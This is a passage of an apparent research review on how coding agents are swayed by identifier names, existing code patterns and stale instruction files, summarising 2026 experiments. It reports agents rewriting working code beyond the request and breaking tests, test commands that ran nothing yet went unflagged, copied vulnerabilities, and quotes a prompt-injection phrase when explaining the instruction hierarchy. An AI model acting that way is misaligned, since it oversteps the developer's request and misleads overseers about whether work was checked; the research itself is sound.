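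Another problem with treating the loss as lost familiarity is that the new names can mislead the agent. "Ledger" is a real word, and an agent that sees `LedgerSuite` could reasonably expect something to do with accounts. SchrodingerRepo picks plausible words to make the project look natural, so some of its names will be misleading in the sense used in the snippet experiments. It has no version with neutral names, so the six or seven points may combine the effects of lost familiarity, names that no longer describe the code, and names that mislead.

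### Missing paths and wrong paths

Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, test the effects of missing and wrong names separately, though only in file paths. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B to rank up to 100 candidate files by how likely each was to need a change, based on the bug report, the file's path and its first 50 lines of code. They then replaced only the paths. Meaningless codes lowered the share of issues with a correct file in first place by about 16 percentage points, and readable paths built from unrelated projects' names lowered it by about 21. The difference could be chance, so most of the damage seems to come from losing the right name, with perhaps a little more from reading a wrong one.

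A more direct conflict between path and code had a larger effect. Swapping the path of a correctly ranked file with that of a random candidate led the model to rank the random file first 63.4% of the time, even though the code in each file had not changed. A version trained with shuffled paths in half of its examples made the same mistake 1.1% of the time.

The researchers trained two versions of the model, one with the 50-line previews and one without. They scored about the same on the standard benchmark, putting a correct file first for 57.0% and 55.7% of issues. With meaningless paths, the version that could see code still put a correct file first for 39.7% of issues, while the other did so for 0.3%.

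These models could not open a whole file or run a search. Chen, Lao and colleagues therefore also tested systems that could, on 193 issues where meaningless codes replaced the file paths. Performance collapsed for Agentless, a fixed pipeline that relies heavily on paths to choose files. It dropped steeply for GPT-4.1-mini but held steady for gpt-6.1-sol, a much newer reasoning model. So access to tools is not enough, and the model also has to use them well when the paths are useless. The result for gpt-6.1-sol is probably the best guide to current agents, though the names inside the files were intact and the systems only had to find the right file.

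Real projects rarely lose all their names at once. For 862 issues whose correct file had been renamed at some point, the researchers showed the 14-billion-parameter model the file's earliest recorded path. The model then ranked a correct file first 3.5 percentage points less often. These realistic outdated names did much less harm than the artificial ones.

### Decoys and false trails

A search can also go wrong when the right names are present but other code matches too. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 transformations that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, some of which plant such matches. One adds a method that does nothing, named after a method mentioned in the issue. Another adds an unused variable containing a string from the issue. An agent that searches for that name or string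 finds the decoy along with the real code. Other transformations swap the branches of an `if` statement, split strings in two, or replace the names of local variables with synonyms.

Each altered repository received three transformations chosen at random. The researchers ran four models in two harnesses on 54 tasks, 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 altered versions, for 17,280 runs. Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. In the other harness, OpenCode, the same model lost less than any of the other three on that benchmark, so a model's result in one combination is a poor guide to its result in another.

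In one transcript, Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the issue and was misled by several of the planted strings. In another, Kimi K2.5 wrote an incorrect fix and ran the tests. One failed, which was evidence that the fix was wrong, but the agent blamed the failure on an odd-looking string that the researchers had split, and submitted the fix anyway.

Agents could also detect the changes. MiniMax M2.5 looked at one project's commit history, found that the strange code had arrived in the latest commit, and reverted it. This happened so often in early trials that the researchers limited how many files could contain decoys. Access to commit history is one clear advantage agents have over models that see only a snippet. A misleading name that has been in a project for five years would be harder to spot this way.

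The study is a weak test of renaming. It picks three transformations at random from 14, so only about a fifth of the selections include the one that renames variables. That transformation changes only local variables, which matter less for finding a file than class or function names do. The rest of the effect comes from decoys and restructured code.

Li and colleagues made much harsher changes to SWE-bench Verified. They renamed the file that needed fixing, placed near-identical fake files beside it, routed its imports through a chain of four intermediate files, and moved its constants into separate data files. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1 from 38.4% to 18.2%. After one exploratory step, the agents tended to take another, and they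 were slower to start editing. These results show that opening more files doesn't guarantee finding the answer. Unlike a plain renaming, though, these changes add work even for an expert, who would have to follow the imports and rule out the fakes.

### Renaming that keeps the meaning

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, found that renaming had almost no effect. Metamorphic transformations are changes that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming. Drăgoi tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on 25 tasks from two Java projects. A language model suggested new names that fitted the code and resembled the old ones, and a tool applied about 900 of them per task. Each agent attempted each version of each task ten times.

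Among runs whose code compiled, renaming changed the average score by +0.02 percentage points for Claude Code and −0.29 for Codex CLI. Scores varied far more between repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions, typically by 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex CLI. When Drăgoi also restructured the code and reordered its methods, both agents searched and read roughly 14% more, but most of these increases could have been due to chance.

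The thesis shows that a careful rename to equally good names is unlikely to cause an agent obvious trouble. The renaming disrupts memory of exact names while keeping their meaning, but the result doesn't establish that such memory is unimportant, because the experiment differs from SchrodingerRepo in several other ways. The renaming covered only the files in the official fix and those up to two steps away, so an agent could still recognise the rest of the project. The score was the percentage of tests passed, and most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests. A run could therefore miss the fix entirely and still score highly if it left everything else working, and a small drop in the number of tasks solved could easily go unnoticed in the average.

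### What renaming costs an agent that can investigate

An agent can usually make up for lost names by searching, reading and running more code, so the main effect is extra work, though some tasks still fail. The loss of six or seven points in SchrodingerRepo probably overestimates the effect on a private project, where the agent has no memory of the code to lose. It probably also overestimates the effect on the strongest current models, if the steady result for gpt-6.1-sol carries over to names inside files. It could underestimate the effect on a project full of abandoned code whose names match what developers ask for. Nobody has yet tested the same agent on two versions of an unfamiliar repository, one with neutral names throughout and one with misleading names throughout, which would separate these effects much better.

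Names also matter less for intent in these benchmarks than they often do in developers' requests. A SWE-bench issue describes what is wrong, and often what should happen instead, so the agent mainly needs names to find the code. A developer's request may not say what should happen instead. Renaming an identifier such as `public_id_string` then also removes a hint about what the developer wants, and the agent could not recover that hint by running the code.

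## Experiments that vary the patterns already in the code

A SWE-bench task has a known fix, so hidden tests can mark the agent's work right or wrong. But many decisions that a request leaves open have more than one acceptable answer. Numeric and string IDs both work, for example, and a test that accepted only one would be testing a preference. To learn how agents make such decisions, researchers can change the existing code, keep the request the same, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

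Zhu and colleagues did this with the task API from the opening example. They picked six decisions with two acceptable answers each, and labelled one answer the baseline and the other the alternative:

| Decision | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| ID format | number, `"id": 1` | string, `"id": "1"` |
| Field names in the response | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Shape of the response | the task's fields directly | the fields inside a `data` wrapper |
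| Name of a true/false field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Reporting a missing task | return a 404 error from the handler | raise an error that shared code turns into a 404 |
| Turning a priority into a label | a chain of `if` statements | a lookup table |

The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol in Codex CLI. Each agent did each task 15 times under each condition, starting from a fresh copy of the repository.

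### With and without code to copy

The researchers first removed every existing handler and left only the data model and setup code. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents chose the lookup table for priority labels and the baseline for everything else. The exception was a Sonnet run that wrote a chain of `if` statements.

The close agreement between the two companies' models is less surprising because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, each of these choices is the most direct way to do the job in Python. A string ID needs a conversion and a `data` wrapper adds a layer, and the task gave no reason for either.

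The researchers then put the six handlers back, all written in the style the agents had not chosen. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. For example, they used a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs when there was nothing to copy, but in none of the 60 runs where every handler had a chain of `if` statements. An agent's choices in an empty project are therefore a poor guide to what it will write in an established one.

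In the runs with existing handlers, the request included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code, but didn't describe those conventions. This is realistic, since contribution guidelines often include a similar line, but it means that agents that copied the handlers were partly obeying an instruction. The result shows that agents can work out an unstated convention from a handful of files, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would do so unasked.

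### How many examples, and where

An instruction to follow the existing conventions doesn't help much when the code is inconsistent. The API has three handlers for tasks (create, update and list) and three for projects. The agent is extending tasks, so the task handlers are the local precedents. Zhu and colleagues call projects, which are similar, a *sibling resource*. They switched some handlers in one group to the alternative pattern and left all the others at the baseline.

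The table shows how many runs out of 60 used the alternative, with the four agents combined. (One of the runs with a single string-ID handler could not be classified, so that figure is out of 59.)

| Decision | 1 task handler | 2 task handlers | 3 task handlers | 3 project handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID format | 13 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field names | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Response shape | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
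| True/false name | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Missing task | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
| Priority label | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |

Across all six decisions, use of the alternative rose from 0% with no local examples to 21% with one, 49% with two and 96% with three. Three examples in the project handlers led to the alternative in only 13 of 360 runs (about 4%), and one or two examples there never did.

The last two columns are the best comparison because the repository as a whole is evenly split in both, with three handlers each way. The agents followed the task handlers almost every time. The project handlers had some influence when they agreed with the local code. Sonnet used the `data` wrapper in 8 of 15 runs when only the task handlers had it, and in all 15 when the project handlers had it too.

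The experiment doesn't show whether the agents preferred the task handlers for their location or for their closer relation to the request, because the two always went together. Either way, the preference often makes sense. For example, a client program that already reads tasks from one endpoint will expect the same ID format from the next. The preference makes less sense for error handling, which a team may well want to keep consistent throughout the program.

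The rows of the table also differ a lot. One example was enough for the agents to adopt the new error style in 45% of runs, but they almost never wrote `is_completed` until all three task handlers used that kind of name. The agents' defaults don't explain these differences. By default, they prefer lookup tables and never raise shared errors, yet the figures for those two rows are nearly identical.

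The file that holds the example can matter as much as the number of examples. In the main experiment, a single local example was always in the list handler. The researchers also moved examples to other handlers for four combinations of agent and decision. With one string-ID example, Sonnet used strings in 10 of 15 runs when the example was in the list handler, 3 when it was in the update handler and 1 when it was in the create handler. Sonnet followed a single `projectId` example in the list handler in 11 runs, but never followed two examples in the other handlers. For gpt-6-sol, moving two string-ID examples changed the number of runs that used strings from 0 of 15 to 15 of 15. Moving examples had no detectable effect on Opus 4.8.

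The overall figure of 21% for one example would therefore probably have been lower if the example had been in a different file. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the list handler had so much influence. One likely reason is that it does nearly the same job as the new endpoint. Both read tasks from the database and return them, while the other two handlers change the data. If so, the agents copy the most similar code instead of weighing all the files equally. That is reasonable, but it means one outdated handler could influence the agents more than two current ones.

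### Open-source repositories

Zhu and colleagues rewrote handlers in four open-source web projects in Python, Go and TypeScript to check whether agents also follow local code outside a purpose-built API. They tested two of the decisions, error handling and response shape, and gave the agents no guidance on either.

All 945 working solutions that could be classified followed the local handlers in how they handled errors. For the shape of the response, 355 of 417 working solutions (85%) followed the local handlers. The other 62 all left out a `data` wrapper that the local handlers used. When the local handlers had no wrapper, no agent added one. In the Go project, Sonnet left out the wrapper in all 30 runs where the local code had it, while gpt-6-sol included it in all 30. So at least some agents keep to a default for some decisions even when the local code differs. Changing the sibling resource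 had no detectable effect on either decision.

These results make it unlikely that the controlled experiment's findings were due only to its small repository or its prompt. But they cover only two decisions, in projects where the researchers had made the local handlers uniform. Real handlers are often less consistent, and only the controlled experiment tested what agents do when the handlers follow different patterns.

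### When the existing code is insecure

In these experiments either choice was acceptable, so copying the local code did no harm. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the code an agent might copy has a security flaw.

The researchers took 20 known memory-safety bugs, such as reading past the end of a block of memory, from five C and C++ projects. For each bug, they cut out the surrounding code and asked an agent to write it again from a short description that didn't mention security. They did this in two versions of the repository. Similar code elsewhere in the project was written safely in one version, for example with a check on the size of the input, and unsafely in the other. They then compiled the agent's code and ran it on an input known to trigger the original bug.

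All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

Agents copied nearby patterns even though the basic prompt did not mention the existing code. When Sun and colleagues added a request to "follow the same structure and code style", the gap between the two versions grew. The instruction in Zhu and colleagues' earlier study therefore probably strengthened the effect, but it is unlikely to have created it.

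A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap, but every agent still did worse with the insecure version. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web application in a repository that already held several unrelated ones. Compared with the request to follow the existing applications' style, the warning reduced the harm from insecure applications, but it also reduced the benefit from secure ones. The agents seemed to rely less on the existing code in general, without getting better at telling good examples from bad.

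Without such an instruction, insecure neighbours in that second experiment lowered the share of correct and secure applications by only 3.4 points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Both effects were much smaller than in the C and C++ projects. This fits the weak influence of sibling resources in the task API, although the two sets of tasks differ too much to compare directly.

Sun and colleagues also had the agents review their own vulnerable code for bugs, and the agents found the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5%. The controlled comparison supports this explanation, though an explanation given afterwards doesn't prove what caused the choice. So in many cases the agent could have recognised the flaw but copied it anyway.

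*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how one insecure example affects the code that language models write, using 74 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The models received a fixed selection of code that included the right safeguard, such as a permission check. When the insecure example was added, the share of solutions that worked but could be attacked rose by 6.3 points. Unrelated code of the same length, in the same place, raised it by 0.6 points, so most of the harm came from what the example contained rather than from the extra text.

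Those models couldn't explore the repository. When Yu and colleagues ran agents that could, the agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks where the repository contained an insecure example, they found it in 43% to 51% of runs. The agents mostly searched by what the code does, which turns up flawed code as easily as sound code. They looked for names connected with the code's function, such as a file format, in 71% of searches and used security terms in only 9%.

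General untidiness seems to matter less than a specific bad example. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made cleaner and messier versions of six repositories without changing their behaviour, then ran Claude Code on 33 tasks in both, for 660 runs. The pass rate didn't change. In the cleaner versions, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. The researchers work for SonarSource, whose product they used to measure cleanliness. The main result, the pass rate, comes from hidden tests of behaviour, so it doesn't show whether agents wrote messier code in the messier repositories.

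### Names that suggest a requirement

Agents can also pick up a pattern from the names in existing code, and can infer from a name a requirement that nobody stated. Eicher and Irgolic (2026) had agents build a document-management API and then extend it twice. The researchers added the prefix `secure_`, `safe_`, `energetic_`, `lazy_` or `unsafe_` to the names of the first four functions. A control group had no prefix. A fresh agent handled each step, so it inherited only the code from the previous one. The requests for the two extensions were the same in every group and didn't mention the prefix.

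Each of the six groups had three runs. In all three `secure_` runs, an agent added password fields and hashed the passwords (stored them in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse). This happened in none of the other 15 runs. The task did not mention logins or passwords.

Three runs is a very small group, but the split is so clean that chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose that password hashing had nothing to do with the prefix and simply turned up in three of the 18 runs. The probability that those three would be exactly the `secure_` runs is

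$$p = \frac{1}{\binom{18}{3}} = \frac{1}{816} \approx 0.001$$

This p-value comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Any of the six groups could have stood out this way, so a cautious reader would multiply the p-value by six. The result, about 0.007, is still good evidence that the prefix had an effect on this project.

This result is poor evidence about the size of the effect. The 95% confidence intervals allow a true rate as low as about 29% for the group with three out of three, and as high as about 22% for the runs with none out of 15. Comparing the three runs with the three control runs alone gives a two-sided p-value of only 0.1. The correction for six groups also assumes that the researchers had decided in advance to measure password hashing. If they noticed it while reading the code, many other features could have stood out instead, and the corrected p-value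 of 0.007 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All the runs built the same application, so they can't show how often a prefix would change a different application.

The finding is at least plausible. A function called `secure_create_user` suggests passwords, and a developer who chose that name might well want them hashed. But the agents treated the name as a reason to add a feature to the task, not just as a hint about how to do it.

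Agents also copied the prefixes. An agent that saw `secure_create_user` named its own function `secure_upload_document`, which gave the next agent another example to follow. The prefixes mostly stopped when an agent started a new, separate part of the project, though `energetic_` carried over in two of three runs. This roughly fits the preference for local code in the task API.

Yu and colleagues found some larger-scale evidence that models use names in this way. When they gave a safeguard a neutral name throughout the repository, the share of secure solutions fell by 3.1 percentage points overall and by 4.6 on web tasks. Models are apparently more likely to use a permission check properly when its name identifies it as one.

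A name can also suggest the wrong requirement. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a code change or a reported gap in the documentation and asked them to update the user documentation if necessary. Of the 292 items, 87 needed no documentation change. On the 35 of these that the researchers kept for the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly left the documentation alone 85.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5.5.

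Liu and colleagues found that many of the unnecessary edits began with a misleading cue, such as an internal part of the program whose name sounded like something users would see, or an existing documentation page that mentioned the changed component. The agent took the cue as proof that users would notice the change, and described an internal reorganisation that made no difference to them. Once it had decided to edit, it tended to look for somewhere to put the text, even if it later found evidence that no edit was needed.

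Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the unnecessary edits began with a name, so this is an observation from reading transcripts and not a measured effect. Some of the "no change needed" labels are also uncertain because they rest only on the fact that nobody updated the documentation within 90 days, and developers sometimes forget to update it.

The agents also made the opposite mistake. An agent would search the documentation for a feature, find nothing, and conclude that the project had deliberately left it undocumented. In some of these cases, the agent had been asked to write the missing page. A search finds nothing whether the omission was deliberate or an oversight, so a missing page is weak evidence of a convention.

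### Turning examples into a rule

In their audit of 1,267 documentation updates, Liu and colleagues found that 26.3% involved an agent misreading partial evidence or concluding too much from it, for instance by turning one example into a general rule. One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers, uses a new update method by default. That is true of new installations, but those created with version 3 keep the old method unless the user switches. The agent explained this later in the same update, but its opening statement left out the condition.

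He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, built a tool called RepoNorm to avoid this kind of mistake. It studies a repository before anyone gives an agent a task, and writes down the project's conventions for agents to consult. It calls them norms, and represents each one in four parts:

$$n = (r, s, c, e)$$

Here $r$ is the rule, $s$ its scope (the files or code it covers), $c$ the condition under which it applies, and $e$ any exception. In the Helm example, the rule would be "uses the new update method by default" and the condition "when creating a new installation".

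RepoNorm takes some norms from written sources, such as contribution guides and configuration files, and infers others from the code. He and colleagues illustrate the second method with Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other documents. Jinja has functions called filters, which change a value before it appears on the page. For example, `first` returns the first item in a list, and `random` returns a random one. If the list is empty, both return a special "undefined" value whose behaviour the developer can configure.

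From these two filters, RepoNorm forms the hypothesis that any filter that reduces a list to a single value should return "undefined" when the list is empty. It then labels each function in the file as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. The filters `last`, `min` and `max` support it. But for an empty list, `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string.

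These counterexamples show that the rule is too broad, so RepoNorm narrows it to filters that *select* an item from the list, which leaves out `sum` and `join`, and checks it again. This is more useful than keeping the broad rule and listing the two filters as exceptions, because the narrower rule also gives the right answer for a new filter. For example, an agent adding a filter that calculates an average would have no reason to think that the rule covers it.

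RepoNorm also looks at whether the examples are independent. The filters `min` and `max` share a helper function, so they count as one decision. Similarly, three handlers in the task API that return numeric IDs could reflect three decisions, or just one if a developer wrote the first handler and copied it twice.

A second round of checks then accepts the norm, rejects it, or marks it for review. If necessary, RepoNorm also checks the commit history, for example to see whether developers preserved a behaviour when they moved the code. It labels each norm by how much authority it has. A convention inferred only from code, like the one in Jinja, is "observed", while norms from written sources can be "recommended" or "required". This is close to the distinction between mores and laws that Allamanis and colleagues drew in 2014.

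### Do agents follow the conventions better?

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 coding tasks from six fairly small Python projects. They had compiled a separate list of 160 norms for these projects and checked each solution against the ones that applied. The three models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are cheaper and weaker than the agents in most of the experiments above.

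Without help, the models often missed conventions even when their code worked. In one Jinja task, Qwen's solution passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that the contribution guide requires. A task in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, involved a convention that exists only in the code. When Tiktoken's encoder rejects certain malformed characters, the existing code repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. DeepSeek added a way to encode text in chunks that called the same encoder without the repair step but still passed all 18 functional checks.

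Agents working on the task API readily copied local code. Copying an ID format only required them to notice how a neighbouring handler looked. In the Tiktoken case, DeepSeek had to recognise that its new code could hit the same problem as the old code. But one run with a weaker model can't show that this difference explains the result.

The next table shows how RepoNorm changed compliance, which is the average share of applicable norms that a solution followed. The middle column gives relative improvements, so a 10% improvement on a rate of 60% raises it to 66%.

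| Norms | Relative change across the three models | DeepSeek, without → with RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|
| All | +7.42% to +10.77% | 65.6% → 72.6% |
| Contribution norms (tests, documentation, changelogs, style and similar) | +31.64% to +45.44% | 33.8% → 49.2% |
| Behavioural norms (what the code does and what it offers other code) | −1.03% to +3.05% | 96.5% → 96.0% |
| Norms that the task description didn't state | +11.34% to +17.69% | 52.1% → 61.3% |

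The extra guidance clearly helped with contribution norms. Ordinary generated documentation of the same projects changed overall compliance by less than 3% in either direction, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from giving the models more text.

It is less clear that the improvement came from inferring rules from code. Projects often write down their requirements for tests and changelogs, and a tool can find those without any counterexamples. RepoNorm made no measurable difference on norms about behaviour, such as the Jinja filter rule and the Tiktoken repair step. The models already followed most of those norms, which left little room to improve. He and colleagues didn't test the parts of RepoNorm separately, so their results don't show how much the careful inference contributed.

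RepoNorm accepts norms cautiously, which limits its coverage. In a sample of 300 accepted norms, 86% were entirely correct, but the accepted set fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms on the researchers' list. When an automated reviewer admitted more of the uncertain norms, full coverage rose to 84, while the share that were entirely correct fell to 75%. Agents with RepoNorm also used about a third more tokens.

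Functional test results improved by 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even with RepoNorm, few solutions passed every functional test and followed every applicable norm. DeepSeek produced 10 such solutions out of 121, up from four without RepoNorm. Later changes to the code can also make the norms RepoNorm produces wrong.

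## Experiments that set written instructions against the code

Agents nearly always copied the task API's existing handlers when nobody told them otherwise. But a project's written instructions can disagree with its code. A team may write down a new convention before converting the old code, or change the code and forget to update the instructions. In several experiments from 2026, researchers created such conflicts, and the agents usually followed the written instruction, which is sometimes but not always what a developer would have wanted.

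### A new rule against old code

Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when a new rule contradicts every existing example. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-6-sol on two of their six decisions, the ID format and the `data` wrapper. All six handlers in the task API used one style, and the researchers wanted the new endpoint to use the other. The task description contained no guidance, a written rule, a short code example of the new style, or both the rule and the example. A run succeeded if the code passed the hidden tests and used the new style.

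| Successes out of 15 | No guidance | Written rule | Code example | Rule and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID format, Sonnet | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| ID format, gpt-6-sol | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrapper, Sonnet | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Wrapper, gpt-6-sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total out of 60 | 0 | 59 | 38 | 60 |

The code example worked every time for gpt-6-sol but often failed for Sonnet. Sonnet never followed the example for the ID format, which is a bit surprising because a single string-ID handler had led it to use strings in 10 of 15 runs in the earlier experiment. In this experiment, the example was in the request itself, but all six handlers contradicted it.

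The rule differed from the example in two ways. It put the new style into words, and it included a statement that it took priority over the existing handlers. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the rule's success came from that statement.

The rule's location made no detectable difference. In a separate set of runs, agents succeeded in all 60 with the rule in the task description and all 60 with it in the instruction file. The rule also worked in the four open-source projects, where the researchers removed the `data` wrapper from the local handlers and put a rule requiring it in the instruction file. Agents succeeded in 117 of 120 runs with the rule and in none of 120 without it. In the Go project, Sonnet had never added a wrapper when the local handlers had one, but it added one in all 15 runs when the rule required it.

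### An old rule against newer code

A *stale instruction* is a line in an instruction file that was correct until a later code change made it wrong. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects to imitate this situation. Each had working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The instruction file specified a different convention from the one the code consistently followed. For example, the file might specify `print()` for reporting progress when every module used Python's logging system.

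Each feature required four or five such choices, from 16 kinds. For every kind, the convention that was in the file in some projects was in the code in others, which prevented a model's general preferences from deciding the result. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, for 320 runs. In half of the runs, the user's own instruction file contained an extra sentence that gave the code precedence.

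Without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code's final reply pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. One reply listed four existing modules and blamed the code for the conflict, complaining that the modules' conventions "go against CLAUDE.md".

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 of the 80 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When the researchers restored the project's original tests and ran them, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import `Column`.

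These rewrites caused all the test failures in the study. In the other runs, the new code worked but didn't match the code around it. Codex's rewrites are also harder to defend than following the file in new code, because the developer had asked only for a feature.

The extra sentence told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. It raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The rewrites stopped, and all 160 runs passed the tests and reported conflicts. Xu and Wu didn't test the two instructions separately, so some of the improvement may have come from the request for a report, since an agent that has to list inconsistencies will probably look harder for them.

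The exceptions were how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. Xu and Wu don't explain why. It may be because these choices affect how new code exchanges data with old code, so a mismatch could cause an error, whereas a program can mix `print()` and logging without trouble.

Mohammadi and colleagues found no such exception for money. They put ten rules in a file called `STYLE.md` and had the existing code contradict either four or all ten of them. In 39 trials across two harnesses, the agents followed the written standard on every contested decision, even when it required the worse practice. For example, they stored money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code stored it in whole cents.

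The researchers then measured what a wrong standard costs, using ten trials per condition and 3,385 decisions:

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| Good code and a standard that agreed with it | 100% |
| Good code and no standard | 33% |
| Good code and a standard that required the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a team should delete an out-of-date convention file. That follows if the file is wrong about everything that matters, as it was here. Most real files presumably have a few wrong lines among many correct ones, and the difference between 33% and 100% suggests that the correct lines help a lot.

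The 33% is also low compared with the task API, where agents followed uniform local code in 96% of runs. The task API's prompt told agents to follow the existing conventions, and its handlers were closely related to the new endpoint, so either difference could explain the gap. If agents copy the code less reliably in other projects, a written standard could make more of a difference there.

An instruction file with dozens of rules is unlikely to get the near-perfect compliance that Zhu and colleagues saw with one rule. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, spread over the system prompt, project files, user requests and other places. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. Every model did worse on rules that went against its usual behaviour, by 5.8 percentage points on average. The percentages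 are rough, because a language model did most of the scoring and a different model agreed with it on only 62% of a sample.

### Stale commands and locations

An agent can follow an outdated rule about `print()` without ever getting an error. If a line gives the wrong folder, the agent finds out as soon as it looks there. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real lines of this kind from active open-source projects:

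- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, the instruction file gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved.
- In aghub, a project written in Rust, it listed the steps for adding a component and named an old folder for the code.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, it named a file whose contents had moved elsewhere.

The researchers introduced small bugs and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them in Claude Code. Each of the 22 tasks had three versions, in which the relevant line of the written instructions was stale, corrected or missing. There were 732 runs in total.

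With the stale line in place, agents used the old path in 78 of 80 pyflow runs, 55 of 80 aghub runs and none of 84 cog runs. Mehtiyev and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task required. Every pyflow task ended with a test run, so the agent needed a test command and used the one in the file. No cog task required the file that the stale line named, and the agents found the right code within two calls.

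In aghub, how often the agents used the outdated folder depended on the bug report. When the report mentioned only the general area of the bug, the agents needed somewhere to start and used the folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, Haiku usually searched for the name and used the folder in only 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still used it in 12 of 20, although the report also named the function's current module. So a stale line can influence an agent even when the request contains better information. The results cover only three lines from three projects, though, and the kind of line, the project and the tasks all varied together, so their effects can't be separated.

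The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three versions, so a benchmark that checked only the final code would have missed that some test commands ran no tests. The old pyflow folder no longer existed, so the test command returned an error without running any tests. But the agents had added `| tail` or `| head` to shorten the output, and by default the shell then reports whether the shortening succeeded, not whether the tests did. In 64 of the 80 stale runs, at least one such command ran no tests, and Claude Code never marked it as a failure. Sonnet's first check of its own fix tested nothing in 19 of its 40 stale runs.

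Sonnet did run real tests later in every case, so the stale command mostly caused extra work. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per pyflow run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This exploratory result didn't survive correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers detected no clear difference for Haiku or in the other two projects. Two extra calls hardly matter in one session, but they can add up because the harness loads the same line every time.

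Agents rarely told the developer about the line. Of the 133 runs in which they used an old path, they recovered in 130, but only 21 final replies mentioned the mismatch. No reply suggested correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The developer had only asked for a bug fix, and an agent that leaves unrelated files alone is often doing the right thing. But the agents could have mentioned the problem with almost no extra effort.

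Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. No agent used an old path when the line was correct. When the line was missing, agents still guessed the old aghub folder in 20 of 80 runs, apparently from the structure of the code. Deleting the stale pyflow test command didn't save Sonnet any calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

### Why agents follow the written instruction

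Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to models ranking messages above tool output. The agent receives the instruction file in a message and the code as tool output. Model developers train this ranking mainly to prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides a line such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or a file. According to Xu and Wu, the same training leads an agent to rank an outdated line in the instruction file above the current code.

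The ranking dates from a 2024 proposal by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, called the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a more exact version. Their order is system, developer, user, tool, where "developer" means whoever built the application. The model starts with every possible response and goes down the list, narrowing the set at each step:

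$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

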